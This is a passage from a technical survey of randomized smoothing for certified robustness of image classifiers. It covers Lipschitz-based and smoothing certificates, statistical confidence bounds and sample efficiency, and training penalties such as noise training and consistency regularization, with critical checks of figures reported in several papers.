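The combined certificate does best at every radius. Smoothing scores zero at radius 0.5 because of the choice of r. The averaged margin can't exceed 3, so the smoothing radius can't exceed 3/(5√2), or about 0.42, while the combined radius can reach 0.54. Both smoothed methods took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.004 for the deterministic one. Because of this extra time and the randomness of sampling, Delattre and colleagues warn against concluding that the random procedure is inherently better.

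The reported gain is larger than the theorem can explain. If the smoothing and combined certificates differ only in their constants, 5 and 3.95, an image with a combined radius of 0.25 has a smoothing radius of 0.198. The combined accuracy at 0.25 should then be no higher than the smoothing accuracy at 0.19, but the table lists 39.09% for combined and 31.99% for smoothing. The figures at 0.28 have the same problem. Something else must differ between the two columns, but the paper's description of the test does not identify it. The theorem supports a radius about 26% larger, but the 11-point accuracy gain at radius 0.25 is weaker evidence of an improvement.

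The experiment does not support the variance argument either. The Poincaré bound is uninformative when σL exceeds r/2 (1/2 for a probability), and here σL is 3/√π, or about 0.56r. The bound allows an output variance of up to r²/π, or 2.86, but a score between 0 and 3 cannot have a variance above 2.25. Because the ten scores have a fixed total, a single score changes at most √0.9 times as fast as the whole vector. Using this fact lowers the bound to 2.58, which is still too high to be useful.

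According to the paper, both smoothed certificates use the same network and noise level. Their output variance is therefore the same, so it cannot explain why one certifies more images than the other.

### Using the average as well as the slope

A smoothed score near 0 or 1 can change only slowly at first, but a certificate with a single slope bound does not use this. Cohen and colleagues' radius does, but it does not use L. A more careful version of their worst-case argument can use both.

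In their argument, the worst base classifier with average p1 at x has a flat boundary where its output jumps from 1 to 0. A score with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump, so the worst such score falls from 1 to 0 along a straight ramp of slope L in the direction of the perturbation. No permitted score falls faster, so any other score with the same average at x must be lower than the ramp on the near side and higher on the far side. Moving the input toward the far side therefore lowers that score's average less than it lowers the ramp's. The smoothed ramp reaches one half at the ramp's midpoint, so the certified radius is the distance from x to that midpoint.

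The next table compares the certificates for σ = 0.5 and L = 0.8, which is almost exactly the optimal combination for a class probability. The runner-up is assumed to have all the remaining probability, as in Cohen and colleagues' simpler formula.

| Certificate | Radius at p1 = 0.9 | Radius at p1 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Base constant L alone | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Combined slope bound (erf) | 0.63 | 0.78 |
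| Cohen and colleagues' radius | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Worst-case ramp, using p1 and L | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The erf bound alone gives about the same radius as Cohen and colleagues' formula at p1 = 0.9 and a much smaller one at p1 = 0.99. Using p1 and L together increases the standard radius by 24% at p1 = 0.9 and by 21% at p1 = 0.99.

These gains come from knowing L. A base network with a smaller L is not necessarily more robust, and Cohen and colleagues' certificate, which does not use L, can give it a smaller radius. Suppose that the top class's score falls from 1 to 0 across a flat boundary 0.80 away from x, again with σ = 0.5. By symmetry, the smoothed score is one half on this boundary whatever the slope, so the slope does not move the boundary. If the base score is a hard vote, p1 is about 0.94 and Cohen and colleagues' radius is 0.80. If the score falls with slope 0.8, p1 is only 0.9 and their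 radius shrinks to 0.64. The certificate that also uses L still gives 0.80.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) also includes the base network's Lipschitz constant in a smoothing certificate. Delattre and colleagues consider this reasonable because networks trained on noisy images, or built on diffusion models, tend to develop low local Lipschitz constants. But as with the variance bound, a low constant near the image is not enough for a guarantee, because the noisy copies land much further away.

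### Lipschitz scores in diffusion classifiers

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, considered the same slope problem for a score between 0 and 1. They correctly reduced it to a ramp of slope L but did not determine the ramp's position, and concluded that an exact formula seemed out of reach and the answer would need numerical approximation. However, their remaining integral equals L times the probability that the noisy input lands on the ramp. That probability is largest when the ramp is centred on x, which gives Delattre and colleagues' erf formula.

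They mainly studied the diffusion classifier, which has a finite Lipschitz constant without any special layers. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. To classify an image, it adds noise at many levels, has the model reconstruct the image once for each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest reconstruction error. Each error is an average over Gaussian noise, so it can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, much like a smoothed score.

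From this, Chen and colleagues derived a certificate whose radius cannot exceed 0.39, which corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of about 1.28. The average certified radius was only 0.156. When they searched for the steepest gradient on CIFAR-10 test images, they found none above 0.02, less than a sixtieth of the constant they had proved. This suggests that the proved constant is much larger than necessary, but the search could have missed steeper gradients elsewhere. Robustness also depends on the margin, so a small gradient alone does not show that a classifier is robust.

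To certify larger radii, they adapted the classifier to noisy images and applied randomized smoothing. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, they certified 70.7% of a sample of 512 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, which their Lipschitz certificate could not do. They used Cohen and colleagues' radius, so the result does not depend on the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant in 2026

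The erf bound requires a base network with a proved value of L. Lipschitz-bounded networks provide one by design, because no layer increases distances and the whole network therefore has a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train them. The first adds a penalty during training that pushes the weight matrices toward the permitted set but does not guarantee that they reach it. The second computes each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a permitted result. The third uses an optimiser that moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths.

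These networks can certify an input in a single forward pass, using the margin rule from Tsuzuku and colleagues. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, also gives the rule for other distance measures. The networks' weakness has been accuracy on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, and that making them larger soon stopped helping. They used the third training method to build networks with one to two billion parameters and report that performance kept improving with size. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 was up to 8% higher than for earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks.

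One difficulty was combining information from different parts of an image. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly also reversing the sign of every pixel value. They therefore replaced convolutions with plain shifts, which have no parameters to learn.

Transformers remain a problem because of their attention layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. If one smooths a transformer without proving a limit on its slope, the erf bound reduces to the limit from smoothing alone. More training data helps Lipschitz-bounded networks, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy.

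Errors in computing L can also make certificates invalid. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at radius 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded.

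An error in L would also affect the combined certificate, but smoothing limits the effect. At σ*, the combined slope bound is 79% of the smoothing limit, which holds for any base network. So even if the claimed L were completely wrong, the combined bound would overstate the radius by at most about 27%.

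## How output variance affects the number of samples needed

To allow for sampling error, one subtracts a shift from the top class's observed average and puts the result into Cohen and colleagues' radius formula. The shift must be large enough that this result exceeds the true average with probability at most α. Output variance affects their certificate only through the size of the shift.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on perceptual hashes (short codes for recognising altered copies of an image), still follows Cohen and colleagues in using one set of noisy copies to choose the top class and another to estimate its average. If the same copies were used for both steps, a class could be chosen because of lucky draws that also inflate its estimated average. With two equally likely classes, this would double the chance of a false certificate, because either class could get the lucky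 draws.

### Four ways to bound the average

The Clopper–Pearson method works only for votes. If k of the n copies vote for the class, the lower bound on p is the smallest value for which k or more votes have probability at least α. This is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The method uses the exact distribution of the vote count, so it accounts for the variance p(1 − p) automatically.

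Softmax and sparsemax outputs are not votes and need a different method. Three inequalities give a shift for the average of n outputs, where V is their sample variance and ln is the natural logarithm:

- Hoeffding: √(ln(2/α) / (2n))
- empirical Bernstein: √(2V · ln(2/α) / n) + 7 · ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))
- Gaussian tail bound: σL · √(2 · ln(2/α) / n)

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so its shift does not depend on their variance. For outputs with low variance, Delattre and colleagues recommend Maurer and Pontil's 2009 empirical Bernstein inequality. Its first term equals Hoeffding's shift when V = 0.25, the largest possible variance, and shrinks as the standard deviation falls. The second term does not depend on the variance.

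The Gaussian tail bound uses a proved Lipschitz constant L instead of the measured variance. A function with this constant exceeds its mean under Gaussian noise by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²L²)). The average over n copies is a function of all n noise vectors joined into one Gaussian vector, and its Lipschitz constant is L/√n. Substituting L/√n for L and solving for t gives the shift. This shift is smaller than Hoeffding's only when σL < 1/2, which is also when the Poincaré bound on the variance is below 0.25.

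The Poincaré inequality is weaker than this tail bound because it limits the variance but not the probability of a large error. For n = 10,000, α = 0.001 and σL = 0.1, combining the Poincaré bound with Chebyshev's inequality gives a shift of 0.032, which is worse than Hoeffding's. The ordinary Bernstein inequality also uses the fact that the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and it takes a known limit on the variance instead of a measured variance. With the Poincaré limit of 0.01, it gives a much smaller shift of 0.0042.

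### From shifts to radii

The next table uses 10,000 copies and α = 0.001.

| Method | Shift |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0195 |
| Empirical Bernstein, variance 0.25 | 0.0213 |
| Empirical Bernstein, variance 0.01 | 0.0057 |
| Gaussian tail bound, σL = 0.1 | 0.0039 |

At the maximum variance, the second term in Bernstein's formula makes its shift slightly larger than Hoeffding's, but at variance 0.01 its shift is less than a third of Hoeffding's. The Hoeffding and Gaussian formulas allow for errors in both directions. If only a lower bound is needed, ln(1/α) can replace ln(2/α), which reduces their shifts by about 5%. Bernstein's formula already covers only one direction, and its factor of 2 allows for the chance that the sample variance is too low.

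The effect on the radius is smaller than one might expect from these differences. The table below gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̂ − shift), in units of σ, for two observed averages p̂. A vote has variance 0.09 at p̂ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p̂ = 0.99.

| Method | Radius at p̂ = 0.9 | Radius at p̂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling error | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Clopper–Pearson, votes | 1.23 | 2.21 |
| Hoeffding | 1.18 | 1.89 |
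| Bernstein, variance of a vote | 1.21 | 2.15 |
| Bernstein, a tenth of that variance | 1.25 | 2.23 |
| Gaussian tail bound, σL = 0.1 | 1.26 | 2.20 |

For votes, removing all sampling error would increase the radius by about 4% at p̂ = 0.9 and 5% at p̂ = 0.99. Lowering the output variance cannot increase it by more than this unless the average also changes. The choice of confidence bound matters more at p̂ = 0.99, where Φ⁻¹ is steep and Hoeffding's shift reduces the radius by 19%. Even there, Bernstein's bound with a tenth of the variance gives a radius less than 1% larger than Clopper–Pearson gives on ordinary votes.

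For a network with a proved σL of 0.1 and an average output of 0.9, the Lipschitz constant alone gives a radius of 0.4/L, or 4σ, which is three times the radius from Cohen and colleagues' formula. The Gaussian tail bound is therefore most useful for sampling when L is so small that the Lipschitz constant gives a larger radius than their formula.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, studied how the radius depends on n. They approximated the distribution of the vote share by a Gaussian and obtained

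R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p1 − z√(p1(1 − p1)/n)),

where z is about 3.09 for α = 0.001. The formula shows that cutting the output variance tenfold has the same effect as taking ten times as many copies. At p1 = 0.9 it gives a radius of 1.27σ with 100,000 copies and 1.13σ with 1,000, so a hundredfold saving costs 11% of the radius. From their analysis and experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Seferis and colleagues report that 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduce the radius by about 20%.

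### When low variance stops helping

The Gaussian approximation fails when nearly all copies agree. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the sample variance is zero, but Clopper–Pearson allows a radius of at most 3.20σ. The empirical Bernstein shift reduces to its second term, 0.0018, which limits the radius to 2.92σ. Hoeffding's limit is 2.06σ.

No valid method based only on the observed outputs can avoid a limitation of this kind. An outcome with probability 0.0001 would usually appear at most twice in 10,000 copies, and often not at all, so agreement among the copies does not rule it out. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the two regimes for votes. When np(1 − p) is large, the width of the interval is proportional to √(p(1 − p) · ln(1/α)/n). Once np(1 − p) is close to 1, the width is proportional to ln(1/α)/n,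 and lower variance no longer makes the interval narrower.

With 10,000 copies, the two terms of the empirical Bernstein bound are equal at a variance of about 0.002. Because of the second term, low variance helps least when there are few copies. With 1,000 copies and an observed average of 0.9, Clopper–Pearson on votes gives a radius of 1.11σ. Empirical Bernstein on outputs with a tenth of the votes' variance gives 1.13σ, a gain of little more than 1%.

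Clopper–Pearson is slightly conservative because n votes have only n + 1 possible totals. Its actual failure probability is usually below α, and it is zero when the true p exceeds α^(1/n). Voráček removes this slack by drawing a random number w between 0 and 1 and giving the observed total only the weight w in the calculation. The failure probability is then exactly α, and he proves that no other valid interval is better. For 10,000 unanimous votes, the typical gain in radius is small, from 3.20σ to 3.23σ at w = 0.5. In one case in a thousand, w is so small that the lower bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, and these cases account for the method's permitted failures.

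### Predictions close to a tie

When the top two classes are nearly tied, sampling error determines whether the input can be certified at all. A class with p1 = 0.51 has a true radius of 0.025σ. With 10,000 samples, Clopper–Pearson certifies the input only if the class wins at least about 51.6% of the votes, which happens in about one run in seven. With 100,000 samples, it almost always certifies the input. If the outputs had the same average but a variance of 0.01, Bernstein would usually certify the input with 10,000 samples, though only at a radius of about 0.01σ. Such certificates affect certified accuracy at radius zero but hardly change it at larger radii.

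Ruling out a tie depends on the variance relative to the squared distance of the average from one half, so lowering the variance by moving every output towards one half does not help. Suppose a vote has an average of 0.9, and a second output map moves each output nine tenths of the way to one half. The new outputs are 0.55 and 0.45, their average is 0.54, and their variance falls from 0.09 to 0.0009. The first Bernstein term and the distance of the average from one half both shrink tenfold, but the second term does not shrink, so the number of copies needed to rule out a tie rises from about 70 to about 510. The true radius also drops from 1.28σ to 0.10σ.

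### Several classes at once

All the radii above replace p2 with 1 − p1, so they need only a lower bound on p1. The full formula also requires an upper bound on the probability of every other class, because the true runner-up may not be the class that came second in the sample. The certificate can fail if any of these bounds is wrong.

If each of c bounds fails with probability α, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as cα. Giving each bound a failure probability of α/c keeps that probability at or below α. Delattre and colleagues require the intervals for all classes to hold at once, but the Bernstein formula they give covers a single output, so applying it to each class requires replacing α with α/c.

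Splitting α among the classes reduces the radius only a little, because the shifts depend on α only through a logarithm. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the split increases Bernstein's first term by 38% and its second by 91%. With p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.2, the radius without sampling error is 0.29σ. With 10,000 votes and the Gaussian approximation for the vote shares, it falls to 0.25σ if every bound uses the full α, 0.24σ if ten classes share α, and 0.23σ if a thousand do. The split is still worthwhile here, because the simpler formula gives no certificate.

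Delattre and colleagues compared the two formulas on ImageNet, using the Bernstein bound with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. At σ = 0.5, they list 1.28 for the full formula and 0.59 for the simpler one. These numbers cannot be distances in the usual units, because the table lists 5.89 at σ = 0.25, where the bound's second term alone limits the radius to 0.73. The values make sense if the calculation left out the factor σ/2, an omission that would not affect the ratio between the two formulas. But in that case, the calculation probably also did not divide α among the thousand classes, because dividing it would have limited the value listed at σ = 0.25 to 5.42.

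### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Fixing n in advance wastes copies on easy images. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 copies are enough to reduce the chance of mistaking an average of 0.5 for one below 0.4 to about 2 in a billion. But one cannot simply check the interval after every copy and stop when it looks good, because each check is another opportunity for error.

Horváth and colleagues (2022) allowed up to four checks, after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, each with a failure probability of α/4. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every copy, and the probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 1 − α. One of his constructions updates the interval only when the number of copies is a power of two. The update at 2^k copies has a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to at most α however long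 the sampling continues. At 131,072 copies the interval is about 46% wider than one calculated only once, because the guarantee has to hold whenever the sampling stops.

His other construction uses imaginary bets. For every candidate value q of the class probability, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if q were the true value. In a fair game, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the construction discards q once the wealth reaches that level. The remaining candidates form the interval.

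Voráček tested both on CIFAR-10 by checking whether each image could be certified at a given radius. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide.

| Radius | Horváth and colleagues' stages | Powers of two | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

All these averages are below 5% of the usual 100,000 copies. The procedure uses fewer copies because it stops once it has determined whether the radius is above or below the target, without measuring the radius further.

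The number of votes needed for a decision depends mostly on how close the image's p1 is to the threshold. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires p1 to be at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69. A gambler who knew the true p1 would need about 55 votes to reject 0.69 if p1 were 0.9, and about 40,000 if it were 0.70. The variance of a vote rises only from 0.09 to 0.21 between these cases, which is too little to explain needing about 700 times as many votes.

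Variance is still the main reason that a precise estimate of an average not close to 0 or 1 takes many copies. With the same kind of network at σ = 1, Voráček's sequences needed about 21,000 copies per image to narrow the interval to 0.03, and about 200,000 to narrow it to 0.01. Here a tenfold reduction in variance could cut the number of copies by nearly nine tenths. For a yes-or-no certificate at a fixed radius, early stopping saves more copies and does not require changing the network.

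### Reusing or replacing the noisy copies

Low variance can also help when comparing two networks on the same noise. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) considers a modified version of a network that already has a certificate. The method stores the random seeds, recreates the same noisy copies, and counts how often the two networks disagree. Clopper–Pearson then gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate. Subtracting this bound from the old network's lower bound on p1 gives a lower bound on p1 for the new network.

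If the networks never disagree on 1,000 copies, their disagreement rate is at most 0.7%, with a failure probability of 0.001. A fresh estimate from 1,000 votes with p1 = 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points. Comparing the networks is more precise than making a fresh estimate because disagreements are rare and so have lower variance than the votes. Either the old bound or the disagreement bound can fail, so their failure probabilities add up.

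Lin and colleagues replace most of the network evaluations with an approximation. They run the network once on the clean image and compute how small changes to the input affect its last hidden layer. They treat this relationship as linear and derive a Gaussian distribution for the scores, which also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. They then convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. Drawing 100,000 vectors from it is fast, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound on how often the top class has the highest probability.

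This reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. In the same comparison, Voráček's betting method took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of Dirichlet vectors, but not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real outputs under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one obtained from Gaussian scores when the scores vary little. Their theorem does not bound the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation assumes a short noise vector, whereas the noise on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28.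 The calculated score variance due to noise would be exact if the scores were affine, but a real network's slope may be very different at the noisy copies.

Their own results suggest that this error is large. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with no noise in training, certified accuracy at radius zero was 8.4% for ordinary smoothing and 85.4% for their method. Both methods should certify an image only if the network classifies more than half of its noisy copies correctly. Direct sampling with 100,000 copies estimates that share to within about 0.005, so it could not have failed to detect a clear majority on three quarters of the images. If both results are for the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, most of the faster method's certificates are not valid for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier.

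Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by openly weakening the guarantee. A quick test, such as whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold, decides whether to accept a prediction. They set the threshold using separate unlabelled images. The guarantee is that, for at most 5% of future inputs on average, the test accepts a prediction that an attack has changed. Cohen and colleagues' α instead limits the chance of a false certificate for each input separately.

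On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test accepted 56% of images using one noisy copy per image, plus 50 to choose the class. Ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70%. Running the full procedure only on rejected images raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the guarantee does not apply to any particular input or class, so the errors could be concentrated in one kind of image.

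## Training experiments that lower gradients or output variance

Delattre and colleagues argue for slowly varying base networks in three steps. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a lower Lipschitz constant L lowers the upper bound on the output variance. Lower variance makes the estimated average more precise, which allows a larger certified radius. The first two steps are mathematically guaranteed. The third also requires the average to stay the same, but training with a penalty changes the average along with the rest of the network.

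Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint on L can be too restrictive and reduce performance. Neither of the two experiments in the main part of their paper trains networks with different values of L, so neither tests the argument. One uses a single network with L = 5, and the other uses existing networks. The evidence on training comes from studies whose methods for raising certified accuracy were based on other arguments.

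### Shrinking every score toward one half

In a two-class problem, replacing each class probability h with 1/2 + a(h − 1/2), where a is between 0 and 1, multiplies L and the standard deviation of the output by a. This satisfies every recommendation in the argument, but it also multiplies the distance between the average and one half by a. The table shows the effect of a = 1/2 on a class whose probability is close to 0.7 on half of the noisy copies and close to 0.9 on the other half.

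| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | L | L/2 |
| Standard deviation of the output | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average output | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Radius from the Lipschitz constant | 0.3/L | 0.3/L |
| Cohen and colleagues' radius for averaged outputs | 0.84σ | 0.39σ |
| Share of votes for the class | 100% | 100% |

The variance is a quarter as large, but no radius has grown. A training penalty is therefore useful only if it lowers output variation relative to the margin.

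### Why variation relative to the margin matters

Variance can affect the radius without any sampling error. Take the raw scores of two classes, and let the margin of the top class over the other have mean M and standard deviation s under noise. If the margin has a Gaussian distribution, it is positive with probability Φ(M/s). That is the top class's share of the votes, so Cohen and colleagues' radius σΦ⁻¹(p1) becomes

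R = σM/s.

With σ = 0.5, M = 1 and s = 0.5, the class wins 97.7% of the votes and the radius is 1. Reducing s to 0.4 raises the share to 99.4% and the radius to 1.25. The radius grows because fewer noisy copies land on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and it would grow by the same amount if we knew the averages exactly.

If the score vector has Lipschitz constant L, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality implies that s is at most √2·σL, and the formula then gives an R of at least M/(√2·L). This is Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin certificate, with the margin averaged over the noise. A low L therefore favours a large radius, provided M does not shrink with it.

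The formula is exact only when the margin is Gaussian, as it would be for an affine score function. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) modelled scores as Gaussian in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* and compared the model with the outputs of 50 small networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using 1,000 noise vectors per image. They report excellent agreement at σ = 0.25 and good agreement at σ = 1.

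### Penalties on the Lipschitz constant and on the gradient

The most direct way to lower L is to add a penalty on the network's weights. With p(x) for the probability that the base network gives to the correct class, the loss for one training image is

−log p(x) + λ · Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖².

Wⱼ is the weight matrix of layer j, and ‖Wⱼ‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product of the spectral norms bounds the L of the raw scores, so smaller norms give a smaller bound. Delattre and colleagues list several works that regularise individual layers in this way, but quote no results for smoothed classifiers. They also cite a 2022 study by Béthune and colleagues for a trade-off between a network's Lipschitz constant and its performance at a given margin.

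A network can reduce this penalty by scaling down its last layer, which shrinks all scores without changing any vote. The term −log p(x) counteracts this by favoring high probabilities for the correct class, but a large λ can outweigh it. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method avoids the problem by requiring a margin proportional to L.

A penalty on the global constant also restricts the network in places that noisy copies almost never reach. One can instead penalise the quantity in the inequality itself, the mean squared gradient at noisy inputs:

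E[−log p(x + ε) + λσ²‖∇p(x + ε)‖²].

Minimising a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which adds computation to each training step. It also penalises small, fast ripples in the output heavily, although they contribute almost nothing to the output variance. Penalising the variance instead avoids both drawbacks. The variance is half the mean squared difference between the outputs on two independent noisy copies of an input, so estimating it requires no gradient with respect to the input.

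### The variance penalty in ordinary noise training

Training on noisy images, which is the baseline in nearly all smoothing experiments, already penalises output variance. The squared-error loss shows this exactly. Let the target y be 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + ε). Then

E[(h(x + ε) − y)²] = (ĥ(x) − y)² + Var h(x + ε).

The noise-trained network therefore minimises the squared error of the smoothed output plus the output variance, with no added penalty term.

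When σ is small, the variance is close to σ²‖∇h(x)‖² and the average is close to h(x) + (σ²/2)Δh(x), where Δh is the sum of the second derivatives. Substituting both gives

(h(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇h(x)‖² + σ²(h(x) − y)Δh(x).

If h(x) is close to the true probability of the class at x, the last term nearly averages to zero over the labels, leaving the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared gradient with weight σ². In 1995, Bishop published this equivalence between training with noise and a gradient penalty. Unlike the exact identity, the expansion assumes that h is nearly linear over the range of the noise, which is doubtful at the noise levels used in smoothing.

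Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, −log p, instead of squared error. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out two versions of this loss, one that averages the loss over noisy copies, as in noise training, and one that applies the loss to the averaged output. The paper calls the noise-training loss a lower bound on the loss of the smoothed classifier. For cross-entropy it is an upper bound, because −log is convex and Jensen's inequality gives

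E[−log p(x + ε)] ≥ −log E[p(x + ε)].

The lower bound applies to the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss. The two sides of the bound differ by approximately the output variance divided by twice the square of the average output. For the earlier outputs of 0.7 and 0.9, the noise-training loss is 0.231 and the loss of the average is 0.223. Halving each output's distance from 0.5 reduces the difference from 0.008 to 0.003, but it raises the noise-training loss to 0.434, so minimizing that loss does not favor the change.

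*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) reports that training with noise reduces the set of functions that can fit the training data, which makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less expressive. Test accuracy may fall, but the gap between training and test accuracy also narrows. Based on experiments with random labels, the paper attributes these effects to the noise in training rather than the smoothing afterwards.

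### When noise training helps

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied whether noise training always improves the smoothed classifier. They considered two classes and assumed that training finds the best possible classifier for the training data, with or without noise. They compared the smoothed classifiers' error rates on clean inputs. Their analysis uses exact averages, so more precise sampling cannot explain any benefit of noise training.

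The answer depends on how far apart the regions of a class lie, called the interference distance. The main example has one input dimension and uniform noise. In a version with illustrative numbers, class 1 occupies two intervals of length 0.10 separated by a gap of 0.04, and class 0 occupies the gap and both outer sides. The test inputs are spread evenly over the two intervals and the gap, and smoothing averages the votes over a window of width 0.44.

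Without noise training, class 1 fills a length of at most 0.20 in the smoothing window, or 45% of it, so the smoothed classifier always returns class 0 and is wrong on 83% of the inputs. Training the base classifier on inputs with uniform noise over a window of width 0.10 changes this result. Inside the gap, 60% of the noisy training data comes from class 1, so the base classifier assigns the gap to class 1 too. Class 1 then fills a length of up to 0.24 in the smoothing window, or 55% of it, and the smoothed classifier always returns class 1. It is wrong only on the inputs in the gap, which make up 17% of the total.

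If the regions are round and far apart, noise training has no gap to fill. It shrinks each region, and smoothing shrinks it again. Pal and Sulam proved that any amount of training noise increases the clean error on such data. In simulations with discs placed at random in a square, noise training never helped at the largest separation, but at smaller separations it helped once the smoothing noise was strong enough.

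Pal and Sulam also trained convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with many noise levels between 0 and 1, and smoothed each network at many levels. Training with some noise always lowered the error rate, which suggests that images resemble the case with closely packed regions. The best training noise level often differed from the smoothing level, although Cohen and colleagues had used the same level for both. The results explain why training with noise can make a smoothed network's predictions more accurate, but Pal and Sulam measured only clean error, not certified radii or output variances.

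### Penalties on disagreement between noisy copies

Other methods penalise changes in the output under noise more strongly than noise training does. Write F(x) for the vector of class probabilities, and CE(F, q) = −Σₖ qₖ log Fₖ for the cross-entropy between a prediction F and a target q. Stability training, which Li and colleagues applied to smoothing, classifies the clean image and penalises the difference between its output and that of a noisy copy:

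CE(F(x), y) + λ · CE(F(x), F(x + ε)).

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, dropped the clean image. They compare each noisy output with the average F̄(x) of the noisy outputs:

CE(F(x + ε), y) + λ · CE(F(x + ε), F̄(x)).

Both terms are averages over the noise. Two noisy copies per image are enough in practice, but one is too few because there is nothing to compare it with. Jeong and Shin start by observing that if a network's output is constant around x, every vote goes to the same class, so the certified radius is as large as possible. This argument uses the share of votes directly and needs no bound on the gradient.

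They also tried two other penalties. One is the squared distance between two noisy outputs, whose mean is exactly twice the output variance summed over the classes. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ F̄ₖ log(F̄ₖ/Fₖ), which is approximately half the sum over the classes of the variance divided by the mean. The consistency penalty equals the KL penalty plus the entropy of F̄(x), −Σₖ F̄ₖ log F̄ₖ, which is large when F̄(x) is close to uniform.

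The entropy term determines the result when all outputs shrink toward one half. Halving each output's distance from one half in the two-class example, where the outputs are 0.7 and 0.9, has the following effect.

| Penalty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Consistency (KL plus entropy) | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The first two penalties favour the shrinkage, while the consistency penalty discourages it. In Jeong and Shin's experiments on MNIST, the squared-distance and KL penalties often pushed predictions too close to uniform when λ was large. Both improved certified robustness over noise training, but neither reached the average certified radius of the consistency penalty. The squared-distance experiment is the closest one here to a test of penalising output variance alone, and its result supports only a moderate penalty.

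Another trivial solution to the consistency penalty is a network that gives the same confident answer to every image. Such a network has no output variance, a large margin and the maximum certified radius everywhere. Training with λ = 40 on MNIST often produced one, with accuracy no better than chance. The classification term has to remain strong enough to prevent this.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

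Salman and colleagues proposed SmoothAdv, which attacks the averaged output during training. For each image, it searches for the shift δ of length at most r that most reduces the average probability of the correct class, and then trains the network on the loss

−log E[p(x + δ + ε)].

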